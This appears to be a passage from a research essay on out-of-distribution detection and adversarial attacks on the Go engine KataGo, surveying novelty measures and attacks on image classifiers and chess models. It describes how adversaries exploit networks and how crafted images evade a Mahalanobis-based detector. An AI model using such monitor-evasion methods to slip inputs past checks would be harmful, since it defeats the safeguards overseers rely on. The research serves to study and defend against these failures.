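Even a perfect model could miss a rare property, because −log p(x) scores single boards. Suppose that one self-play position in 10,000 contains a large ring, and that boards with rings also make up one in 10,000 of all the boards that could plausibly come up. On average, a board with a ring is then as probable as a board without one, and rings are rare only because few plausible boards have them. If rings came up in self-play at a tenth of that rate, boards with rings would score about 3.3 bits higher on average. If all arrangements of a given number of stones were equally likely, adding one stone to a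 board with sixty would raise the score by about the same amount.

One response is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose a test of this kind. If H is the average of −log p(x) over familiar data, an input passes when

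|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

The test is used because the most probable outcome may hardly ever happen. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 100 times. A run of 100 heads is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are so many sequences with 60 heads that we would never expect to see 100.

The test correctly flagged several of the hard cases from the earlier study. It would flag a ring only if the ring moved the board's likelihood far above or below the normal range. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the test can't detect unfamiliar data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of familiar data, and boards with rings seem more likely to be data of this kind.

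### The score depends on the description

Better generative models wouldn't remove every problem with likelihoods. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a density can change when we merely describe the same data in a different way. For a reversible change of description *f*, the new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The denominator measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Stretching spreads the data out and lowers the density, and squeezing raises it.

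For example, let *x* be a number between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that large values are common and small ones are rare. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. If we record x³ instead, we lose no information, because we can recover x by taking the cube root. But the density of x³ is 2x / (3x²) = 2 / (3x), which is about 0.74 at x = 0.9 and 6.7 at x = 0.1. A measure that flags low density would therefore flag values near 0 if we record x, but values near 1 if we record x³.

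Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible change in how we describe the inputs can give every point any density we like, as long as the densities vary continuously and stay above some positive number. They also prove that we can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even a perfect estimate of the density isn't enough to determine which inputs are novel, unless we have a reason for choosing one description over another.

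Go boards are discrete, and renaming them doesn't change how probable each one is. Le Lan and Dinh note that their argument therefore doesn't carry over directly, but a similar choice remains in deciding which inputs to count as the same. We could count a board and its rotations as one position or as several, and likewise for boards with the same counts of three-by-three patterns.

The original argument does apply to the values inside KataGo's network, since these are continuous. If we multiplied one channel by ten and divided the weights applied to it by ten, the network would play exactly as before, but nearest-neighbour distances would change because that channel would count for much more. The Mahalanobis distance would stay the same because it adjusts for each channel's spread, but a nonlinear transformation of the values can still change it.

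Le Lan and Dinh see more promise in comparing two densities, p(x) / q(x), where *q* describes how unfamiliar inputs are likely to look. Changing how the inputs are described multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so the ratio stays the same. However, someone has to supply *q*. For Go, it could come from the adversary's games, but the score would then measure resemblance to known attacks, and every retuned adversary so far has changed its attack.

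### Different positions with the same features

A distance measure can't separate two inputs if the network gives them the same values. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made such pairs using an image classifier that can run in reverse. Its output has as many values as its input, but it uses only 1,000 of them to choose among 1,000 kinds of object. They took these 1,000 values from one image and the remaining values from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the classifier gave it the same 1,000 values as the first.

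The classifier was about as accurate as standard networks of the time. Jacobsen and colleagues also searched for similar pairs in a standard network that can't run backwards, and found images with different content and almost identical outputs. They suggest that once a few features are enough to classify an object, ordinary training doesn't reward a network for representing everything that matters about it.

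Jacobsen and colleagues call a network too sensitive if its answer changes when the truth doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the truth changes. They point out that one input can show both errors, depending on what we compare it with. KataGo makes both errors on a doomed ring. It is too sensitive to breaks that leave the ring doomed, and too invariant between a doomed ring and a safe one, since it rates both positions as won.

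According to Wu's theory, the network may also give a ring with four liberties a running total of sixteen. Sixteen is a normal number of liberties for a large group, so under a novelty measure that uses this total, the error would make the position look more familiar than it is.

van Amersfoort and colleagues call the merging of familiar and unfamiliar inputs feature collapse. They tested methods whose confidence falls as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. With one of these methods and an unrestricted network, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing, although the network classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly. With a network that approximately preserved distances, the AUROC was 0.959. The two networks also had different designs, so the restriction may not account for the whole improvement.

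The restriction requires that, for some positive constants *a* and *b*,

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents different inputs from getting the same features. The upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. This suits photographs, where changing a few pixels rarely changes the subject. In Go, one stone can decide whether a group of thirty stones lives. An upper limit tight enough to have an effect would make it harder for the network to play well, and a loose one would allow positions with very different outcomes to lie close together.

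KataGo's network seems to distinguish closed rings from broken ones at least partly, because a few channels at layer 26 differ sharply between them. But the values of those channels could still lie within the range of ordinary games with either ring. If the channels mostly track who is ahead, the doomed ring would have the values of a won game.

### Measures that respond to missing features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that many detectors of unfamiliar objects work by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An image classifier calculates a score, called a logit, for each kind of object it knows. A simple and effective novelty measure takes the largest logit and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that this works because an unfamiliar object activates few of the features the classifier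 has learned.

In one test, researchers trained a network on six of the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 and treated the other four as novel. On average, about ten features had an activation of at least 1 for familiar images, compared with about six for novel ones. In another test, they blurred the objects in photographs to find which features depended on the object rather than the background. Across 857 images of unfamiliar objects, missing object features accounted for almost all the variation in the novelty score, while wrongly active features contributed almost nothing.

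They predicted that hiding a familiar object should then make it look novel. When they blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC for separating familiar objects from novel ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54, which supports this prediction. They also predict that a picture containing both a familiar object and a new one would get past the detector, because the familiar object activates all the usual features, and that an attacker could easily hide a novel image by raising one of the logits.

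The ring is like the picture with two objects. A large wall, solid connections and apparently dead enemy stones are all present, so a measure of missing features would detect little. The familiar parts join up in a new way, which adds something without removing any of them.

KataGo's confidence that it will win is the closest equivalent in Go to the largest logit. It stays above 99% for most of a typical lost game, so it fails to detect the problem. It is the only simple detector whose failure on rings has been observed rather than inferred.

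Some later work tries to measure novelty directly. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that methods relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by new ones. It adds a score for the part of an input that the known features leave unexplained, which reduces the misses. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that classifiers also lose useful information in their last step, where small weights shrink some features almost to nothing. This helps separate the known kinds of object but removes evidence that an object is of no known kind. Combining the features from before and after this step improved detection of new kinds across several network designs.

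For KataGo, this suggests that a novelty measure should use the middle layers as well as the final estimate, in case the network computes something about rings that it later ignores. Looking for unexplained parts is harder, because each stone in a ring fits a familiar local explanation.

Dietterich and Guyer also found that broader training improves novelty detection. When they trained a classifier on eighty additional kinds of object, its AUROC for separating ten familiar kinds from ten novel ones rose from 0.757 to 0.886. The additional kinds included none of the novel ones, so the network had learned features useful beyond its training examples. Wu's seeded positions might have a similar effect for rings, though nobody has tested this with a novelty measure.

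### A small signal in a large sum

Even a measure that responds to rings can lose the signal when it combines scores from the whole board. Suppose the scores of the 289 three-by-three windows have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and closing a ring raises nine of them to 5, though real windows around a ring would be much less unusual. The average over the board rises by 45/289, or about 0.16.

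If the windows were independent, the average for normal boards would have a standard deviation of 1/17, or about 0.06. The ring would score 2.6 standard deviations above normal, and about one normal position in 250 would score at least as high, which is roughly one false alarm per game. But neighbouring windows overlap, so the average varies more. If the 289 windows were equivalent to only 32 independent ones, the ring would score 0.9 standard deviations above normal, and almost one normal position in five would score at least as high.

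Using the highest window score instead of the average would avoid this dilution, but the measure would then flag a position for any strange local shape, even one unrelated to a ring.

Signals spread across the whole board, like those in the layer 26 channels, survive averaging over points, but variation in the other channels can still hide them. If 256 independent channels follow normal distributions, d² has an average of 256 and a standard deviation of about 23. Two channels that are each four standard deviations from average raise d² by about 30, to 286, and roughly one normal position in ten scores higher than 286. A single channel would be that far from its average in only about one normal position in 16,000.

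The dilution may explain some of the Mahalanobis distance's poor results in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. They compared it with the largest logit on five tasks, each of which required separating familiar kinds of object from new ones in the same image collection:

| Image collection | Largest logit, AUROC | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
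| ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-1K, easier new objects | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet-1K, harder new objects | 0.732 | 0.515 |

Their explanation is that the largest logit uses only the features relevant to one kind of object, while the Mahalanobis distance treats every feature as potentially relevant. A novelty measure for Go could likewise use every channel or only the ones that respond to rings. To use only those, we'd have to know which ones they are, and we know about M4 and K15 only because Wang and colleagues already had examples of the failure.

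### What recent tests in reinforcement learning add

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, as KataGo does. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, point out that most tests of novelty measures use fixed collections of images, whereas a reinforcement-learning program's actions affect what it encounters next. They trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft and compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault. The faults included noisy sensors and a stuck engine, and none were caused by an adversary.

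Each detector learned normal behavior from thirty flights and then scored twenty flights for each fault. The fault began a third of the way through each of those twenty flights. The table gives the average AUROC over all nine faults.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Error in predicting the next state from the current state and action | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a short stretch of the flight | 0.839 |
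| Kernel density | How close the state is to the training states | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differences between separately trained predictors | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and rebuilding the state | 0.705 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How quickly similar flights drift apart | 0.539 |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 |

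Several faults were easy to detect. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise and 0.997 for a sudden shift in the readings. The hardest faults to detect were those in which each state still looked normal. One replaced the current readings with real readings from up to ten steps earlier, and the best AUROC was 0.697. Another distorted the spacecraft's motion only when the main engine fired, and the best AUROC was 0.636.

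These hard cases resemble the ring in that their parts are familiar but wrongly related to each other. But another fault of this type was easy to detect. It shuffled some of the readings in time, so each value was normal but no longer matched the others, and the detector based on short stretches of the flight scored 0.999. A measure can therefore detect a wrong relationship if its description of the data includes that relationship. For rings, the description would need to record whether distant stones connect.

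The transition model, the best detector overall, is hard to apply to Go. The rules never change, so only the opponent's moves can be surprising. We could score each move by how low a probability KataGo's policy assigns to it, but this would give high scores to most beginners as well as to the adversary.

Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector can score well for the wrong reason. The Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared readings from after the start of a fault with readings from before it, but its score also tended to rise during normal flights. When they compared faulty flights with normal ones at the same time step, the AUROC fell to 0.539. A Go measure would need the same check, because the adversary captures the ring late in the game, and a score that simply rose with the number of stones would seem to predict the capture.

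An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. Mittag and colleagues set their threshold at the highest score in a set of normal flights, which keeps false alarms low but delays real ones. With that threshold, the transition model took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps, the model also flagged 38% of normal steps. At that rate, KataGo would get a false alarm on about 47 of its 125 moves in a normal game.

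Detection also depends on the size of the change. When Mittag and colleagues distorted the spacecraft's motion only slightly, the transition model's AUROC was 0.608, and it rose to 0.927 as they increased the distortion. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) finds the same pattern with a different detector. It trains a diffusion model, which learns to rebuild data from noisy copies, on the actions in a set of recorded behaviour and flags any action that the model rebuilds badly. It creates unfamiliar actions by adding random noise to familiar ones. The AUROC rises with the amount of noise and reaches 1.0 at the highest level.

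Tests like these mostly reward a measure for noticing large disturbances, whereas closing a ring takes a single move.

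## Is being vulnerable the same as being out of distribution?

Being vulnerable is not the same as being out of distribution, because programs sometimes succeed on inputs unlike their training data and fail on inputs similar to that data. In the table below, "familiar" means that an input looks normal under a description people used before the attack, such as the local patterns on a Go board or the pixel statistics of a photograph. "Exploited" means that an opponent or an automated search has used the input to make the program fail.

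| | Safe | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | New boards in ordinary games, and nearly all of those boards with a pointless stone added | The few boards where one or two pointless stones cause a blunder, and errors that a search finds on the training distribution itself |
| Unfamiliar | Opponents that play at random or mirror KataGo's moves, and photographs with random noise | The passing attack on KataGo without search, and photographs with noise designed to fool a classifier |

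The ring attack's row in this table depends on whether the description covers the whole game, small windows or rings.

### Strange opponents that KataGo beats

Besides training adversaries, Wang and colleagues wrote four simple opponents by hand:

- Edge plays random legal moves in the outermost square of points that still has room.
- Spiral also starts at the edge but works its way round counterclockwise in a fixed order.
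- Random plays any legal move.
- Mirror copies KataGo's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

All four pass after KataGo passes whenever that would win them the game. Games against them look very little like self-play, but none of the four did well once KataGo had as few as four visits per move.

Edge was the most successful of the hand-written programs, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. Most of these programs' wins came from komi, the points White gets as compensation for moving second, and they almost never won as Black. Once KataGo had the passing patch, none of them did well against it even when it played without search, though Mirror won very occasionally. So Edge's wins seem to have depended on KataGo passing too early.

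A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to Edge and Random when it played without search. The 2022 network did much better against them, although it had trained by playing itself, not opponents like these. Training on ordinary games evidently helped KataGo play very strange ones.

The passing adversary exploits KataGo in positions that are unfamiliar to it. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges these games because they are so different from the games it played against itself in training. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, typically predicted the final score to within two points near the end, while KataGo was off by more than 220. So a network can learn to judge these positions if it sees enough of them.

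However, the passing attack also stops working if KataGo has the patch or searches with 32 visits per move. Neither changes the network or the games it trained on, so the positions are exactly as far out of distribution as before. A position's vulnerability depends on the whole program, including its search and any hand-written rules, while only the training process and the chosen description determine whether it is out of distribution.

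### Ordinary boards with a pointless stone added

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for failures close to normal play. In one test, they added one or two pointless stones to boards from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. A stone counted as pointless if it lay inside one side's territory and changed KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning, made with 800 visits, by at most ten percentage points.

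KataGo then chose a move on the altered board, using much less search. The attack succeeded if KataGo had chosen a good move on the original board, that move was still good on the altered board, and KataGo's new move lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

| KataGo's visits | Games with a blunder, one added stone | Games with a blunder, up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
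| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

Three amateur players checked 100 examples from the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90 of them, and agreed on the rest after a longer discussion. When the target had played without search, they could always see that its new move was losing. When it had searched, they could see this only 70% of the time, because the mistakes were subtler.

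The success rates are per game, and an average game offered about 600,000 altered boards to try. At 50 visits, the attack found roughly one blunder for every 130,000 boards it gave to KataGo. Almost all ordinary boards with a pointless stone are therefore safe. The exploited boards differ from their safe neighbours by only a stone or two, so counting local patterns is unlikely to tell them apart.

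Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are less ordinary than they look. KataGo's network receives the latest moves as well as the board. In the two-stone version, those moves include a pointless one by KataGo on its previous turn, which it would hardly ever play. They add that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The first objection is partly right, because Lan and colleagues also found that the engines rely too heavily on the last move. They averaged the network's policy with the policy it gives when other moves come last in the history. Without search, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. This averaging still gives the unnatural history half the weight, so the experiment doesn't show how many blunders would remain with a natural one. The boards are familiar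 as arrangements of stones, but less so when the order of play is included.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a game into these positions. Tseng and colleagues' adversary induced a two-stone gift, which is a better example of a familiar position that an opponent can exploit, because KataGo reaches that common corner shape by its own moves.

### Steering towards the improbable or towards errors

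An attacker could look for weaknesses by steering toward unfamiliar positions or directly toward errors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) compared these approaches on 24 chess models. Like a language model, each one predicts the next move from the moves so far, and it has to learn the rules from recorded games. The models don't search or try to win. An attack succeeds if the model's top prediction is an illegal move, or that the game has ended when it hasn't.

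The attacker plays White and can make only legal moves. One attack always plays the move to which the model gives the lowest probability, which pushes the game away from the training data. Another plays the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. As a baseline, a third player picks legal moves at random. Each plays from 1,000 openings taken from the model's training games.

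The table shows three of the models, which trained on games of random legal moves. The figures in brackets count only the successes in which the model predicted an illegal move.

| Training games | Random moves | Least probable moves | Moves towards errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95.4% (60.9%) | 94.6% (80.3%) | 99.6% (84.2%) |
| 2 million | 85.4% (29.8%) | 84.1% (61.1%) | 99.9% (69.5%) |
| 10 million | 67.3% (9.3%) | 51.6% (25.6%) | 97.2% (44.5%) |

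Steering towards errors succeeded most often against every model, usually by a wide margin. Balogh and Jelasity found that steering towards improbable moves did about as well as playing at random, perhaps because most improbable moves are essentially random to the model.

The bracketed figures show that improbable moves forced an illegal prediction much more often than random moves did, and came fairly close to the attack aimed at errors for the two smaller training sets. These figures are hard to compare precisely because each game stops at the first error of either kind. Still, unfamiliarity seems to contribute more to errors that break the rules of movement than the overall success rates suggest.

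Unfamiliar openings also made the models easier to break. One model, trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, predicted legal moves in more than 99.8% of test positions. The attack aimed at errors succeeded less than 40% of the time from openings in the model's training data, 67% of the time after 20 random legal moves, and 86% after 60. From the 60-move openings, playing random moves succeeded 50% of the time and playing the least probable moves succeeded 37% of the time.

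The model therefore makes more errors in unfamiliar positions, but a position's unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether the model will err there. The comparison between the two attacks isn't quite even, because the one aimed at errors can test the model's reply to each candidate move, while the one aimed at unfamiliar positions has only the probability of each move.

### Attacked photographs

Researchers in image recognition had been arguing about the same question for years. In 2013 they discovered that tiny changes to a photograph, often invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. One early explanation for these altered images, called adversarial examples, was that the changes push an image off the data manifold, the thin region of possible images that the real world produces.

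*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 images. Several attacks changed each pixel value by at most about 3%, and the model gave the attacked images systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones, even though it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. But random noise of the same size also made the images improbable and reduced the classifier's accuracy far less, so an image can be unfamiliar and still usually be classified correctly.

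Song and colleagues also tried to build a defence from the finding. Their method makes small changes to an incoming image to find a more probable one nearby, then passes the result to the classifier. Accuracy against the strongest attack they tried rose from 32% to 70%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack designed to defeat this defence, which cut the accuracy of a defended classifier to 9%. Attacks that ignore a novelty measure may produce inputs that it scores as clearly unusual, but attackers can also learn to avoid this.

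A generative model can detect pixel noise because the noise disrupts its predictions of each pixel from its neighbours. A ring on a Go board doesn't disrupt its surroundings in the same way, so success at detecting noise in photographs is little evidence that such a model would detect rings.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, knew the exact manifold of their images because a program had drawn them by shifting, rotating and stretching the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. After an ordinary attack, the nearest image the program could have drawn was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold, almost at a right angle to it.

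Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors only among images the program could have produced, by changing how it shifted, rotated or stretched the letter. These errors were significantly harder to find, but they existed, so the same classifier had errors both on and off the manifold. They regard the on-manifold errors as ordinary mistakes on unseen data, and training on them improved accuracy on normal images.

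Two recent papers add evidence that attacked inputs lie off the data manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) studies networks that match pictures with text, and finds that attacks push the networks' internal values in directions rarely seen with clean images. *USAD* (2026) compares attacked CIFAR-10 photographs with clean photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a collection that differs slightly from the training data. Its statistics separate groups of images from the two sources almost perfectly. Harmless and harmful departures from the training data can therefore look very different, and a single scale from familiar to unfamiliar would hide that difference.

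### Errors on the data distribution itself

A clear example of networks failing on familiar inputs comes from an artificial problem. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 and sit in 500-dimensional space. Every point on a sphere is equally probable, so a perfect estimate of the density would give every point on that sphere the same score, including the points a network misclassifies.

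One network was trained on 50 million points and then made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it by moving a point step by step towards an error while keeping it on its sphere, and they did find errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

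No novelty measure based on probability could detect these errors, because each is exactly as probable as any point the network gets right. A randomly chosen point is still unlikely to be an error.

Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler network whose rule they could write down. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it calculates

S = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and assigns the point to the inner sphere if S is below 1. This rule is always right if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million different points, the network had learned such a rule. After training on only a million, 325 of its 500 values were outside the range. Even so, Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

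The errors cancel out on typical points. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, and a typical point spreads that total over all 500 coordinates, so S is close to the average of the α values. If that average is 0.8, the network classifies the point correctly. But if α₁ is 1.2, a point with almost all of its length along the first coordinate has an S of about 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere.

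They also started the network from a correct rule and continued training. The average loss improved, but after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. Training rewards good average performance, which a wrong rule can achieve.

In many dimensions, even a small fraction of errors is enough to put almost every point on the sphere close to one. If a classifier gets a fraction *p* of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 0.99 and n = 500, that is about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart.

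Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so this may not explain attacks on real image classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length text on deep learning theory, calls the result a warning about geometry and considers it unlikely to explain practical attacks by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experiments in which attacks needed smaller changes as image resolution rose. It doesn't establish whether the cause is the geometry, the structure of real images or the networks.

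Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, trace adversarial examples to how many images a network accepts as members of a class. They adjusted random noise until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, such images filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of any one class filled about 10 to 20. Nearly all of the generated images look like noise to people. Because they fill almost every dimension, any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the classifier calls a cat.

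Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional regions of this kind. Even in the most robust, these regions had about 250 dimensions by the same measure. This fits the view that attacks leave the manifold, but leaving it is a weak explanation because almost every direction leads off it. How easily an attack succeeds depends on how the network behaves off the manifold, which varies greatly even among networks that classify the same ten kinds of object.

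### Vulnerability as a lack of coverage

One simple explanation is that programs fail where their training data contain too few examples. Wang and colleagues' conjecture about the passing attack is of this kind, and other results support the explanation. The sphere network learned a correct rule from 50 million points but a wrong one from a million. Balogh and Jelasity's chess models became reliably harder to break as the number of training games grew. Many of them also became extremely unreliable after move 150, the maximum length of their training games, even though the rules for moving pieces don't change there.

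If gaps in training data fully explained these failures, though, models should fail more on rarer inputs, and often they don't. KataGo beats the Mirror and Spiral strategies with hardly any search, although it was never trained against them. Random noise makes a photograph about as improbable as some attacks do, but it harms a model's performance much less.

The same mismatch appears in programs that look for security flaws in software. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses a network's internal values to measure how far different kinds of unfamiliar code lie from the training data. The more distant kinds don't consistently cause more failures. Code from a different project reduces reliability far more than its distance would suggest.

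Whether training covered a position also depends on which positions count as the same kind. KataGo's later training covered rings, but retuned adversaries still won with new variants. A defender of the coverage view can reply that the training didn't cover those variants. That is true only if the variants count as a different kind of position from the rings KataGo trained on, and the number of training examples can't settle whether they do.

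### A wrong rule that rare inputs expose

A network may instead have learned a rule that agrees with the right one on almost all of its training data. David Wu's theory of liberty counting is one such explanation, and researchers could inspect the rule directly in the sphere network with 325 wrong values. Rarity still matters, because training would have corrected frequent failures. But most rare inputs are harmless, and errors occur only where the two rules disagree.

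Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a related mechanism for attacks on images. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each active feature then leaks a little into the others. If feature *i* has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, it adds aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ) to the apparent strength of feature *j*. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the leaks stay small and the network can learn to filter them out. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that the leaks add up. With fifty features at strength 0.2 and an overlap of 0.05 each, the total leak is 0.5, which could be enough to change the answer.

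Small models that squeeze 100 features into 20 units were generally easier to attack when their features overlapped more, and training them on attacked inputs reduced the overlap. Nobody knows how to change the overlap directly in a real image classifier, so the evidence there is only that more robust versions had less apparent overlap, according to an indirect measure. Something similar could happen in KataGo, but nobody has looked for it there.

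Wu's crosscut edits suggest that KataGo misjudges these positions because it uses a wrong rule, rather than simply because they are rare. The edits removed the misjudgement, even though the edited boards are strange too, with a huge group wrapped almost all the way round an enemy group that can't escape. A fairer test would compare equally rare shapes from self-play, including some whose liberties the walking rule counts correctly and some whose liberties it miscounts. If only training coverage mattered, KataGo should do about equally badly on both. If it uses the walking rule, it should do badly mainly on the shapes the rule miscounts. Nobody appears to have run this test.

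The wrong-rule view can also become too flexible, because after any failure one can describe a rule that would have produced it. Wu's version is more useful because it makes predictions, though KataGo's misjudgement of an incomplete ring already counts against the simplest form of that version.

### Out of distribution under some description

Some people would say that every exploited input is out of distribution in some way, even if nobody has yet found the right way to describe it. This is true, but for an uninteresting reason. Let A be the set of boards on which an attack succeeds, and define

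φ(x) = 1 if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

If self-play rarely reaches boards in A, every board in A is out of distribution under φ. If self-play reaches them often, we can split A into smaller sets, down to single boards if necessary, until self-play rarely reaches any one of them, so the claim can never be proven false.

But the same construction works for any set of boards on which KataGo plays perfectly, so being out of distribution in this sense can't explain why KataGo fails on other boards.

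Searching through even reasonable descriptions leads to the same problem as using "is in A" as the description. Suppose each of 1,000 possible features of a board independently marks a random board as unusual 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of them marks a given board is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. So whichever board KataGo loses on, we can almost certainly find some respect in which it was unusual.

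Some definitions make vulnerable positions out of distribution automatically. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the usual definition is ambiguous and describes an alternative in which a set of images is out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is clear and could be useful for monitoring a program. But every set of successful attacks meets it, so calling the attacks out of distribution in this sense doesn't explain why they succeed.

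Le Lan and Dinh point out that a perfect classifier, unlike a density, should give the same answer however we encode its input, as long as the encoding loses no information. Similarly, whether KataGo blunders on a board depends on KataGo and the board, but whether the board is out of distribution also depends on how we chose to describe it.

The claim that vulnerable positions are out of distribution is useful if we fix the description and the threshold first, then check whether they flag exploited boards more often than safe ones. The description "contains a large ring" nearly passes this test for the 2022 network. Wu had already found by hand that other engines misjudged rings, so the idea existed before the attack. If his estimate is right, such rings are rare in self-play, and the original adversary's wins at high visits depend on them.

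The same description fails in other cases. The passing attack and the two-stone gift don't need a ring. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of retraining made large rings common in the training data, and the next adversary still won. We could narrow the description to a ring around a diamond of four stones, but only because we already know that this ring worked.

When people fix a description in advance, an attacker can also try to design inputs that fit it. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered photographs so heavily that people could hardly recognise them, but the classifier still gave its original answer. A separate classifier recognised only about 49% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, while the attacked classifier remained 100% accurate. Detectors based on the attacked classifier's confidence flagged none of these images. A detector based on a Mahalanobis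 distance on that classifier's internal values flagged all of them, until Borji designed the images to keep that distance small as well. The images then got past the detector, and the attack worked as often as before.

There are more general reasons to doubt that one description will work for everything. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that distance measures only test whether an input's features are unusual, and that the best distance depends on which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If some self-play games contain a doomed ring, as Wu suspects, the same board could come from KataGo's training or from an attack. No score computed from that board could distinguish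 the two cases, and KataGo would misjudge the board in both.

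## What kind of check could notice the difference?

Someone relying on a Go engine mainly needs to know whether its evaluation is wrong. Checking for a structure known to cause errors, or testing the evaluation itself, addresses that more directly than measuring how unusual the board is.

### A rule that finds rings

A short program can find every closed ring on a board. It treats the stones of one group as walls, starts outside the edge of the board and spreads to every point it can reach by straight or diagonal steps. Any point it never reaches lies inside a ring. If the ring encloses enemy stones, the program counts the ring's liberties, each empty point once, and reports the ring.

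In the miniature capture shown earlier, the program would reach the 22 points outside Black's fourteen stones but not the six points inside, five of which hold white stones. It would report that Black's stones form a ring with one liberty. This takes a few hundred steps per group, far less computation than running the network once.

The program would miss the ring in the game that Pelrine analysed, because the ring was one stone short when KataGo made its fatal mistake. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in each it had set up either a ring or a ring one stone short. The program could find the incomplete rings by adding a stone at each empty point and checking again, but it would then flag many more harmless boards.

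Most rings aren't in danger, so the program also needs a way to pick out the ones that are. A low liberty count can come too late to be a useful warning. In one of Pelrine's wins, the bot's ring was already beyond saving while it still had several liberties, dozens of moves before he captured it. A better rule would have to work out who wins the capturing race, which is hard.

David Wu added hand-written code to KataGo that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. This fixed a weakness that engines had even with thousands of visits per move. Similar code supplies liberty counts, because engines sometimes missed chances to capture a very large group. The network misjudges rings despite receiving those counts, so an input that marks rings might not correct its evaluation either, at least without further training.

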